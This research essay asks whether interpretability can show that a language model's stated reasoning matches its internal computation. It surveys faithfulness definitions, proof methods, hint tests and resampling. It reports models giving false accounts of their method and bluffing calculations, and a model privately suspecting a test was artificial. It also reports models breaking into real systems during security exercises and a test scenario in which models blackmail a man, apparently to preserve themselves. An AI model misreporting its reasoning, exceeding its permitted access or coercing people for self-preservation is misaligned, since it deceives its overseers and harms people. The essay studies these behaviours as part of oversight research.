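# Can interpretability show that an AI model's internal processing matches what it says?

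## What a model says, what it computes, and how the two can differ

A large language model is a program that continues text a fragment at a time, using billions of numerical operations. Training on large amounts of text produces these operations, and nobody writes them by hand, so even a model's developers cannot explain how it does most of what it does. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out by examining the numbers inside the model. It can be used to check what a model says about its own processing. Models explain their answers when asked, and many now write out long reasoning before answering, but that text may not describe the processing that produced the answer.

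A simple sum shows the problem. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two routes in parallel. One estimates the sum. In this route, patterns of internal activity that respond to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 feed a pattern that represents a sum near 92. The other route works out only the last digit, but does so exactly, because the model has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither route gives the answer alone, but combining them gives 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

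The researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word, got 95, and asked how it had got there. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to make 9. This is a correct account of the schoolbook method, and it overlaps with the real one, since both use the fact about 6 and 9. But the model got the tens digit from an estimate of size, and the traced routes contain no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer given in this conversation and found the same routes, so the model had not switched methods. Their tool, which follows influences through a simplified copy of the model, gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it misses a good deal. It could conceivably have missed a carrying step, though the routes they found lead to 95 without one.

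### From text to numbers and back

Before a model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two steps. The attention step brings information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so the model can use both 36 and 59 when it reaches the equals sign. The second step processes the information collected at each position. Every layer produces a revised list of numbers for every token. These lists are the model's activations, and "a sum near 92" was a pattern in the activations at the equals sign. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in a brain, because they carry the information the model is working with and nobody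 can read them just by looking.

From the activations at the end of the stack, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the whole process again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where Sₖ is the text after k rounds, M is the model, and ⊕ means "with this token added at the end". The text is the only thing that carries information from one round to the next. Real systems do store earlier activations to save time, but the stored numbers hold nothing that the model could not recompute from the text.

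The number of layers in the stack limits how much a model can compute in a single round, and hard problems need more. A model can get past this limit by writing down intermediate results. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. When asked for its perimeter, a model will typically write that it needs the third side, use Pythagoras's theorem to get 13, and add the three lengths to get 30. Once "13" is in the text, later rounds can use it. The text a model writes while working towards an answer or an action is its stated reasoning, or chain of thought.

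Levy and colleagues compare a model writing out its reasoning to a person solving a problem at a whiteboard who forgets everything every ten seconds and may add one word to the board each time. She would write down whatever she needed for the next ten seconds. She might do several sums in her head for each result she recorded, and she might use abbreviations that only she understands. A visitor who read the board as an account of her thinking could easily get it wrong, and so could a reader who took the model's text as a log of its computation.

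Their second example makes the same point with arithmetic. The Catalan numbers, which appear in counting problems, begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and a program can compute each one from those before it. To get 42, it multiplies the earlier numbers in pairs and adds the products (14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14). The program needs the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, but the list does not show the multiplying and adding. The program would work just as well if it stored every number with 10 added, as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtracted the 10 whenever it read the list. So a text can be necessary for reaching an answer without describing how the answer was reached.

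A model's stated reasoning sometimes matches its computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a problem that required the square root of 0.64. The model's written steps included the square root of 64, and its internal activity represented that same step. Levy and colleagues' claim that stated reasoning is not a faithful explanation of what a model does is therefore too strong as a general rule. However, a reader cannot tell from the text when the two match.

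### What training rewards

Lindsey and colleagues attribute Haiku's answer about carrying to how the model learned. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, where people who explain addition write about carrying. It learned to do arithmetic separately, by being trained to predict the next token, which reinforced whatever internal method worked. No step in training compared the explanation with that method.

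Training a model to reason does not automatically check whether its stated reasoning matches its computation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, describes how one of them, R1-Zero, was rewarded for a correct final answer, which a fixed rule could check, and for correct format, which included putting the reasoning between designated markers. The developers deliberately left out any learned judge of the reasoning, because models tend to find ways to exploit such judges. Two attempts with the same correct answer and format therefore earn the same reward, whether or not the text between the markers reports what the model computed. The scheme does favour reasoning that helps the model reach the answer, but text can help without reporting the computation, as the Catalan list does. A learned judge might not have helped, since a judge given only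 the text can reward only what looks like good reasoning.

Barez and colleagues argue that because a model computes many things at once and a narrative is sequential, the narrative can capture at most one of several simultaneous routes. The addition example suggests that this limit is less severe than they claim. The short sentence "I estimated about 92 and worked out that the sum ends in 5" covers both of Haiku's routes. The sequential form of text may well rule out a full description of a long computation, but it did not prevent a true answer here.

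There is also direct evidence that training can narrow the gap by teaching models to describe some of their internals. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, to describe which inputs set off a given pattern in the original's activations. They used descriptions from existing interpretability tools as the correct answers, so the trained copy inherits those tools' mistakes. On patterns it had not seen before, the trained copy scored about 76 out of 100 for agreement with the tools' descriptions, while an untrained copy asked what the same patterns meant scored about 40.

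### Faithful and plausible

The standard terms come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's output. Haiku's explanation about carrying is highly plausible, but its central step is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about this combination. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasons.

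Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it carefully, because they would already have to know how the model works. An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights the words it presents as the reasons for each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People would do better with this system than without it because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though every claim it made about which words mattered would be false.

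Researchers disagree about how much an explanation must contain to count as faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will ever be perfectly faithful and want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. Barez and colleagues ask that an explanation identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the output, but they allow it to omit the rest. Some consider even this too demanding. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that stated reasoning is a compressed summary and that critics have mistaken incompleteness for unfaithfulness. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that models, like people, explain a remark in terms of its subject matter rather than by reporting neural activity.

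Both objections are good ones against anyone who expects a model to describe its activations, but they do not excuse Haiku's answer, which was wrong about the arithmetic it had done. Carrying is a step in arithmetic, on the same level as estimating a size or recalling a last digit, and Haiku described carrying when it had apparently not done so. The answer is a good justification, since anyone who follows it will see why 36 and 59 make 95, but Haiku was asked how it had reached that sum.

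### Evidence from outside and from inside

Researchers can test an explanation with two kinds of evidence. Black-box evidence consists only of the model's inputs and outputs. White-box evidence draws on the model's activations or its weights, the numbers set during training.

Black-box evidence can show that a model's written steps did not produce its answer. Suppose that a model working on the triangle writes that the third side is 16 cm, then adds 13 to the other two lengths and gives the correct perimeter. The text alone shows that something other than the written steps produced the answer. Or suppose that a tester inserts a false line into the question, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the answer changes from 30 to 32 while the stated reasoning doesn't mention the line. The tester can detect this by comparing the two outputs. Neither approach works on Haiku's explanation, which is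 coherent, leads to the right answer, and would read the same if it were true. Barez and colleagues conclude that only white-box methods can detect hidden shortcuts of this sort. A pattern of errors over many sums might raise suspicion, but Lindsey and colleagues had to look inside the model to find the two routes.

### Mistakes, bluffs and concealment

Haiku's answer was false, but nothing suggests that it was a lie. Lindsey and colleagues describe a model that has an ability but no insight into it. If nothing available to the model when it wrote the explanation represented the two routes as its method, then it could not have been hiding that method, and its answer was closest to a person's honest mistake about themselves.

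Anthropic found behavior closer to bluffing when it asked the model for a cosine that was too hard for it to compute. The model wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, producing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted value.

Concealment also requires the model to represent the truth internally while its text contradicts or avoids it. Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences, found possible examples. In one safety test, the translations included a suspicion that the scenario was artificial, which the model's own text did not mention. Anthropic warns that these translations can be wrong. Even if this one is right, the omission is weak evidence that the model intended to hide the suspicion, since people also leave most of what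 they notice unsaid.

### Why investigators need to know

A mismatch between what a model says and what it computes matters more when the model is taking actions than when it is doing arithmetic. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security exercises that the models had been told were simulated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) relied heavily on the models' stated reasoning. It reported that the models had mostly believed the targets were part of the exercise, and Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after a longer investigation that included the models' activations, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said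 it believed.

The correction matters because the two explanations call for different remedies. If a model mistook real companies for fictional parts of the exercise, the first step is to fix the exercise. If it recognized that they were real and continued anyway, the fault lies in the model, which may do the same elsewhere. Anthropic's September assessment also stated that relying on a model's own account assumes that the model knows why it acted and reports those reasons honestly. Haiku's account of how it added two-digit numbers did not meet the first condition.

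Many people make both assumptions without testing them. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, using a language model for most of the sorting. They judged that 21.7% based a method or safety argument on the assumption that stated reasoning accurately describes the computation. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did so.

An investigator can study the model's text, its behaviour under altered conditions, and its activations, which a growing set of tools can read and change. None of these shows the model's reasons directly, and each can mislead in its own way. What evidence, then, would justify saying that a model's internal processing matches what it says?

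## Stating the claim precisely, and what a proof of it would take

The evidence an investigator needs depends on what "matches" means, and the word covers at least four different claims:

- the causal claim: the reasons given in the text caused the output;
- the belief claim: the model internally represents as true what it asserts;
- the procedural claim: the computation followed the steps that the text describes;
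- the completeness claim: the text left out nothing that mattered to the output.

Some of these claims can be true of an answer while others are false. In the earlier triangle problem, the model writes that Pythagoras's theorem gives a third side of 13 cm and so a perimeter of 30 cm. Suppose an investigator changes the written 13 to 14 and lets the model continue. It now answers 31, so the written 13 did cause the answer. She also finds that the activations represent the third side as 13, and still do when she rewords the question, which supports the belief claim. But 5, 12, 13 is a textbook triangle. If she traces the computation and finds that the model recalled the 13 from memory without squaring anything, the procedural claim is false. The completeness claim is also false, because the text doesn't mention the recall. If the model had done the squaring and also recognised the triangle,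 the procedural claim would be true but the completeness claim would still be false.

Barez and colleagues don't clearly distinguish procedure from completeness. They count Haiku's account of 36 + 59 as a failure of completeness, and describe texts of this kind as "lossy, not false". But Haiku's statement about carrying would still be false if its account included the missing estimate.

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) define part of this mathematically. For a prompt P, chain of thought C and answer A, the chain is sufficient if knowing it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so that the entropy H(A | C) is low. It is complete if the prompt then adds almost no information about the answer, so that the mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero. It is necessary if changing C changes A. Necessity is the causal claim. It concerns what would have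 happened with a different chain, so reading transcripts cannot establish it. For example, a model may write a correct intermediate step but ignore it and work out the answer from the original problem. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) calls this skip-step reasoning. The resulting transcripts can look exactly like those of a model that used the step.

The other two properties, sufficiency and completeness, are weaker than they sound. Since I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C), it can never exceed H(A | C). A chain that ends by stating the answer leaves almost no uncertainty about it, so the chain counts as sufficient, and therefore complete, however the model reached the answer. Jia and colleagues call the three properties logically independent, which is not quite right, because sufficiency implies completeness. The triangle text would easily pass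 both tests. Completeness in their sense requires only that the text contain the information that determines the answer, and a text can do that while misdescribing the computation.

These properties are also hard to measure. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four other language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. One of the study's measures of necessity, how much the answer shifts when the model cannot look back at its chain of thought, ranked the two models in the wrong order. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which different measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data, as would be expected if they were testing different claims.

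### One transcript, a distribution, or every input

Each of the four claims also needs a scope. Let M(x) mean that the chosen claim holds when the model receives input x. An investigator might assert any of the following:

- M(x₀), for one transcript x₀;
- Pr[M(x)] ≥ 1 − ε, for inputs x drawn from a stated distribution, where ε is a tolerated failure rate;
- M(x), for every possible input x.

Tracing Haiku's sum supports a claim about a single transcript, and perhaps about similar sums. Testing can support a claim about a distribution of inputs. If n randomly drawn inputs produce no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so 80,000 clean tests put it below one in 26,000. This bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests, so it doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker. A model that misreported its reasons once in a million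 prompts would also very probably pass all 80,000 tests.

Completeness and the widest scope are both hard to support because they are universal negatives. Completeness means that nothing inside the model influenced the output without being mentioned, and the widest scope means that there is no input on which the text and the processing differ. A single counterexample refutes either claim, but confirming cases cannot prove it unless they cover every possibility. An investigator who wants to show that a remembered triangle affected the answer has to find that memory, but to show that nothing else affected it, she has to rule out every other pattern in the activations, including patterns nobody has thought to look for. She also cannot test every input, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of a thousand tokens.

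A universal statement can still be proved by an argument that covers every case at once. Such a proof is called a certificate, and it guarantees that a stated property holds over a stated range of inputs. Anything less is evidence that the property probably holds. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on methods that never assume unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen. One of its researchers explains that good behaviour on a sample is weak grounds for trusting the rest, because training has heavily optimised a model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them.

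### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to use an understanding of a model's internals to produce certificates of its performance. They chose a very simple task, in which a model reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. They trained 151 small transformers to do it, each with one layer and one attention head, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

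They then worked out how the models find the largest number. The attention step gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, so the largest gets most of the weight, and the model copies whatever it attends to. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but that matters only when all four are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences.

The theorem to prove is that a model's accuracy is at least some number b. Each proof has two parts. One is a program that calculates b from the model's weights. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the program never returns a number above the true accuracy. Because the argument holds for all weights, a mistaken explanation of the model can only result in a low b, not a false guarantee. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by how much arithmetic the program had to do.

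The simplest program runs the model on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, sequences. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the model, but each number added to the sequence multiplies the computation by 64. Knowing how the model works allows shortcuts. For example, in the sequence 10, 20, 40, 15, attention forms a weighted average of what it copies, so a mixture of 10 and 20 can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two could alone. If the model is right on every sequence that contains 40, ends in 15 and uses at most one other number from the original four, it is also right on 10, 20, 40, 15. Gross and colleagues call the proof based on this argument cubic, because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Their sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size,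 which lets them treat many small numbers together.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than running every sequence, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof further weakens the guarantee steeply. The prover must assume the worst possible value for anything the explanation doesn't cover, and these assumptions can contradict one another. If two parts of the model depend on the same input number, taking the worst case for each part separately can give that number two different values at once. The averaging trick moves the average effect of one part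 into the other before taking worst cases, and this alone doubles the guarantee.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Among the shorter proofs, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation better, even when the proofs were equally long. They also found a lasting obstacle in combining approximation errors. When they approximated several of the model's matrices separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. This made the guarantee vacuous, meaning true but useless, such as a guarantee of at least 0% accuracy. They suspected that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in practice.

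A vacuous result can be informative, though. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to 100 small networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. An earlier explanation of such networks gave no useful guarantee for any of them. A new explanation guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half and 0% for the rest, and inspection showed that many of the networks with a 0% guarantee did not fit the new explanation.

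### Testing the steps of an explanation

A guarantee about accuracy grades an explanation indirectly. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, test the explanation's steps themselves. They write the explanation as a program, h, and cut it and the network, t, into the same number of stages. One translation, α, turns the network's activations after a stage into the terms of the explanation, and another, γ, turns those terms back into activations. The explanation is valid to within an error rate ε if it satisfies four axioms at every stage, each with probability at least 1 − ε over a stated distribution of inputs:

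- Prefix equivalence: after running from the start up to this stage, the network and the explanation are in the same state.
- Component equivalence: if they enter this stage in the same state, they leave it in the same state.
- Prefix replaceability: replacing the network's stages up to this point with the explanation's leaves the final output unchanged.
- Component replaceability: replacing this stage alone leaves the final output unchanged.

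In symbols, prefix equivalence at stage i is

Pr[αᵢ(t₁…ᵢ(x)) = h₁…ᵢ(α₀(x))] ≥ 1 − ε

where t₁…ᵢ means the network's first i stages. The prefix axioms are needed because errors that are tolerable at each stage can add up. The equivalence axioms compare internal states directly, which Palumbo and colleagues say tests based on causal abstraction, a framework that compares the effects of interventions on the network and on the explanation, tend to omit.

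Their main case study is a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied. A formula such as "(a or b) and (b or not c)" is satisfiable if some choice of true or false for each variable makes the whole formula true. Each formula they used had ten clauses and up to five variables, so there were at most 32 choices. The model was right 99.76% of the time. They concluded that its first layer parses the formula into clauses and that 34 neurons in the second layer respond when particular choices satisfy the formula. If any of these neurons responds strongly, the model answers that the formula is satisfiable.

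The parsing stage matched the explanation on every test formula, which gives an ε of 0.0000374. The neurons had two candidate explanations. In the simpler one, each neuron responds if any choice on its list works, while the other uses decision trees and allows some choices to suppress a neuron. The simpler explanation was worse at predicting which neurons were active, with an ε of 0.309 against 0.182. Yet when each explanation replaced the real stages, the simpler one preserved the model's answers better, with an ε of 0.0029 against 0.0128. An investigator who compared only final answers would have preferred the explanation that described the internals less accurately.

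The other case study is a network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113. Other researchers had already explained it as a calculation with sines and cosines. Palumbo and colleagues found a perfect match on their test data when they treated two intermediate states as the same if they had the same later effects. When they compared the values at the second stage to one decimal place, ε rose to 1, the worst possible score. The procedural claim can therefore pass or fail on the same network, depending on how finely its states are divided. The axioms look exact, but all these error rates come from samples, so they are evidence about a distribution.

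### How far proofs have scaled

Gross and colleagues had to devise their proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations at many layers using one list of features, or recurring patterns. The guarantees are useful within certain layers but vacuous for the whole model, even a small one that writes children's stories, again because errors build up. If a layer can stretch a difference in its input by a factor of up to K, the bound on the error after that layer is K times the previous bound plus any new error the layer adds. With K = 2, ten layers turn an early error bound of 0.01 into about 10.

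Other work proves something narrower. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for circuits, the parts of a network that drive a given behaviour. For small image-recognition networks, they can prove that a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output for every image within a set distance of chosen examples. The proof covers infinitely many images, but all of them are close to the examples.

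*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines the simplified stand-ins that researchers often study in place of a language model, as they did when tracing Haiku's sum. In one example, replacing words with synonyms in a sentence about culturing a pathogen made the stand-in's most active features describe workplace culture. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far such stand-ins can depart from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, after synonym swaps. Retraining a stand-in with these proofs in mind tightened the limit by about 90%, but they could still guarantee only that two or three of its 20 strongest features would survive the swaps. Some of this instability is GPT-2's own, since replacing a single word changed its prediction of the next token in 21% of cases. The proofs treat each layer separately because current verification software can't handle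 the whole model.

*AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of tiny networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list, suggests how far off such a proof is. The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and it has not yet managed to understand one with 432. ARC has relaxed the goal from proof to estimates deduced from a model's structure, a direction Gross and colleagues had also suggested. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that such estimates can beat random testing on one simple kind of untrained network with random weights. Unlike a proof, though, an estimate carries no guarantee.

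### What a proof about behaviour leaves open

Even if these obstacles disappeared and someone proved that a large model always adds two-digit numbers correctly, the proof would not show that the model's account of its method was true. Two models could give identical answers to every sum, one by carrying and the other by estimating the total and looking up the last digit. Any theorem about inputs and outputs that holds for one also holds for the other. But "I carried the 1" is true only of the first, so no such theorem can imply it. Similarly, running every sequence through the number-picking model gave the best guarantee but did not show how the model picked.

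A theorem about the internals could do better, but it would have to define carrying. On a loose definition, a model carries if its activations contain a pattern that shows whether the last digits add up to 10 or more. Almost any model that adds correctly meets this definition, because 36, 59 and 95 are enough to show that there was a carry. A stricter definition requires the model to use that pattern to work out the tens digit, and Haiku does not do this on the traced routes. Whether Haiku told the truth depends on which definition is right, so a proof would first need an argument for one of them.

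"Believes" is harder to define than "carries". *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like. The state should be accurate on matters where the model ought to know the truth, coherent across rewordings and logically related sentences, and uniform across subjects. The model should also use it in deciding what to output. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to belief. Probes are small classifiers trained to detect a concept from a model's activations, and some had seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. On one set of common facts, they were right more than 80% of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. A probe that passed this test might still be detecting something that usually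 accompanies truth, such as what most Westerners believe.

Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements can be met to different degrees, so a proof would need to turn them into a measurable quantity and set a cut-off. Proving that a model believed its targets were simulated would then mean showing that this quantity exceeded the cut-off and influenced what the model did. A critic could accept the whole proof and still deny that the quantity was a belief.

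## Testing the stated reasoning from outside

An investigator can test whether a model's stated reasoning caused its answer, and whether it left out something important, without examining the model's internals. To do this, she needs to be able to run the model many times, change what it reads and edit what it writes. She doesn't need to settle what counts as a belief first.

### Planted hints

A hint test adds a clue to a question and checks whether the model reports using it. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a clue such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the answer changes to B, she checks whether the stated reasoning mentions the professor. The result is the share of changed answers whose reasoning mentions the clue. The test works because the tester added the clue and so knows one true cause of the changed answer.

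Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position, but their explanations never mentioned the ordering. When the bias pointed to a wrong answer, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

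The experiment counts against a simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that the planted feature changed the answer while the reasoning stayed approximately constant, in that it never mentioned the feature. However, the feature could still have affected the answer through small differences in the reasoning.

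Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied hint tests to models trained to reason at length. The prompt contained an explicit answer, such as "the answer is C", which the models usually adopted. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Other models have scored much higher. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of cases only the reasoning acknowledged the hint, in 0.5% only the final answer shown to the user did, and in 11.8% neither did. Both did in the remaining cases, about 32%, so the reasoning acknowledged the hint in roughly 88% of all cases. Someone who read only the final answers would have missed most of these acknowledgements.

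The two studies tested different models, and the rate also varies with the type of hint, so the gap between 25% and 88% doesn't show that models have become more honest. A model can also mention a hint without admitting that it influenced the answer, for example by noting the professor's opinion and then claiming to have reached B independently.

Researchers also dispute what a missing mention proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports that many of the texts that failed hint tests passed other measures of faithfulness, more than half of them in some models. Models also mentioned hints far more often when given more computation at answer time. These results are a good reason not to treat a 25% acknowledgement rate as meaning that 75% of the reasoning was false, since the written steps may also have contributed to the answer. But if a hint changed the answer, a text that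 omits the hint does fail the completeness claim.

### Damaging the reasoning

Other tests leave the question alone and interfere with the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues are the usual starting point, with *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). The triangle problem, with its legs of 5 and 12 cm, shows how such tests work:

- Truncation: the tester cuts the text after "c² = 169" and makes the model answer at once. If it still answers 30, it did not need to write the remaining steps.
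- Corruption: she changes a written result, as in the earlier example where 13 became 14, and checks whether the answer follows.
- Paraphrase: she rewords every step but keeps the meaning. If the answer changes, the model was relying on something in the wording that an ordinary reader would miss.

A changed answer is good evidence that the text helped cause it, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may not have used the text, may have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down, or may have reached the answer before writing any reasoning. Barez and colleagues cite Lanham's study and later work for cases in which models made errors in their written steps and still gave correct answers.

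Lanham and colleagues also scored how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, the score rose and then fell with model size within one family of models. A model with 13 billion parameters appeared more faithful than others ranging from 810 million to 175 billion. But the score measures how much a model needed the text, so it doesn't show that medium-sized models are the most honest. A large model may find a problem so easy that cutting its text makes no difference, while a small one may fail with or without the text. In either case, the text could still be a true account of the model's reasoning.

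### One transcript is one draw

A single run of any of these tests can mislead, because the software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different reasoning and a different answer. Suppose a model answers B 40% of the time without a hint and 55% of the time with one. A tester who runs it once without the hint and once with it will see a switch to B 33% of the time (0.60 × 0.55). But two runs without the hint would show the same switch 24% of the time (0.60 × 0.40). Nearly three-quarters of the switches she sees would therefore have happened by chance, and she would wrongly blame the model for not mentioning the hint.

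Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, built a method around this problem. They keep a transcript up to a chosen sentence, discard the rest, and let the model continue many times. This is resampling. To measure what a sentence S does, they compare the outcomes when the model writes S with the outcomes when it writes something different in that place:

importance(S) = D(outcomes without S ‖ outcomes with S)

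Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If there are only two possible outcomes and the probability of one falls from 60% to 57%, D is about 0.002.

Models often restate an idea after someone removes the sentence that expresses it, so Macar and colleagues resample repeatedly until the idea stays out of the text. They call the number of attempts this takes the sentence's resilience, and they measure the sentence's effect using only the runs in which the idea never comes back.

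They tried this on a test scenario in which models blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair, apparently to save themselves. They took 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and ran 100 continuations from every sentence. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, and their removal hardly changed the outcome (D was only 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.

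Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival were probably rationalisations, and that the result challenges the idea that self-preservation drives the blackmail. The evidence is much stronger for the first conclusion. Removing a sentence tests whether that sentence affects the decision, but a motive can affect the decision without appearing in the text, just as an unmentioned hint can. A better way to test the motive would be to remove the threat to the model from the prompt and check whether it still blackmailed.

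The study also casts doubt on tests that insert text. Macar and colleagues tried to deter blackmail by adding sentences that, for example, expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other transcripts had little effect on the blackmail rate. When they instead resampled until the model produced a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and some of these sentences eliminated blackmail. The handwritten sentences also left the neighbouring text unaffected about twice as often (24.5% of the time against 11.4%). So an inserted mistake may have no effect because it doesn't fit the model's train of thought, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the model's reasoning has no influence.

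### Tracing a hint through the text

Resampling can also help show how an unmentioned hint affects a model's answer. Macar and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B each general-knowledge question 100 times with a hint (a professor's wrong suggestion) and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the suggested answer by more than ten percentage points. For each, they chose one transcript that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the professor. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of that transcript, and had it complete the response 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

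As Macar and colleagues added sentences, the share of runs that ended in the suggested answer usually rose gradually, with no single step responsible. They call this "nudged reasoning" and argue that the hint influences many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to check a step, and that the text carries those decisions forward. A reader looking for one bad step might therefore not find one.

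Some of the rise would probably have occurred without a hint. Any transcript that ends in B is likely to move the model towards B as more of the transcript is included in the prompt, whether or not a hint influenced it. To separate the two effects, a tester could repeat the procedure with transcripts that reached B without a hint. They also found more direct evidence of the hint's influence. The word "Wait", which often marks a model reconsidering, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

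Macar and colleagues used a related method to study bias in hiring. They gave Qwen3-8B identical résumés under four names, chosen to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate for an IT job. Models almost never mention race or gender in such reasoning. The researchers generated 500 transcripts for each résumé and name, grouped similar sentences, and measured how the chance of an interview changed after each kind. It fell sharply after the model called the candidate overqualified, and often fell after it mentioned something irrelevant to the job, such as speaking Spanish. The names changed which points the model raised, which helps explain the bias in its decisions. Each point might be a fair comment on the résumé, so the reasoning could be accurate in every sentence and still omit why a candidate was rejected.

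### Asking the model afterwards

An investigator can also ask the model what it did. Haiku's answer about carrying shows that such replies can be wrong, but the investigator can still treat them as evidence, provided she knows how often they are right.

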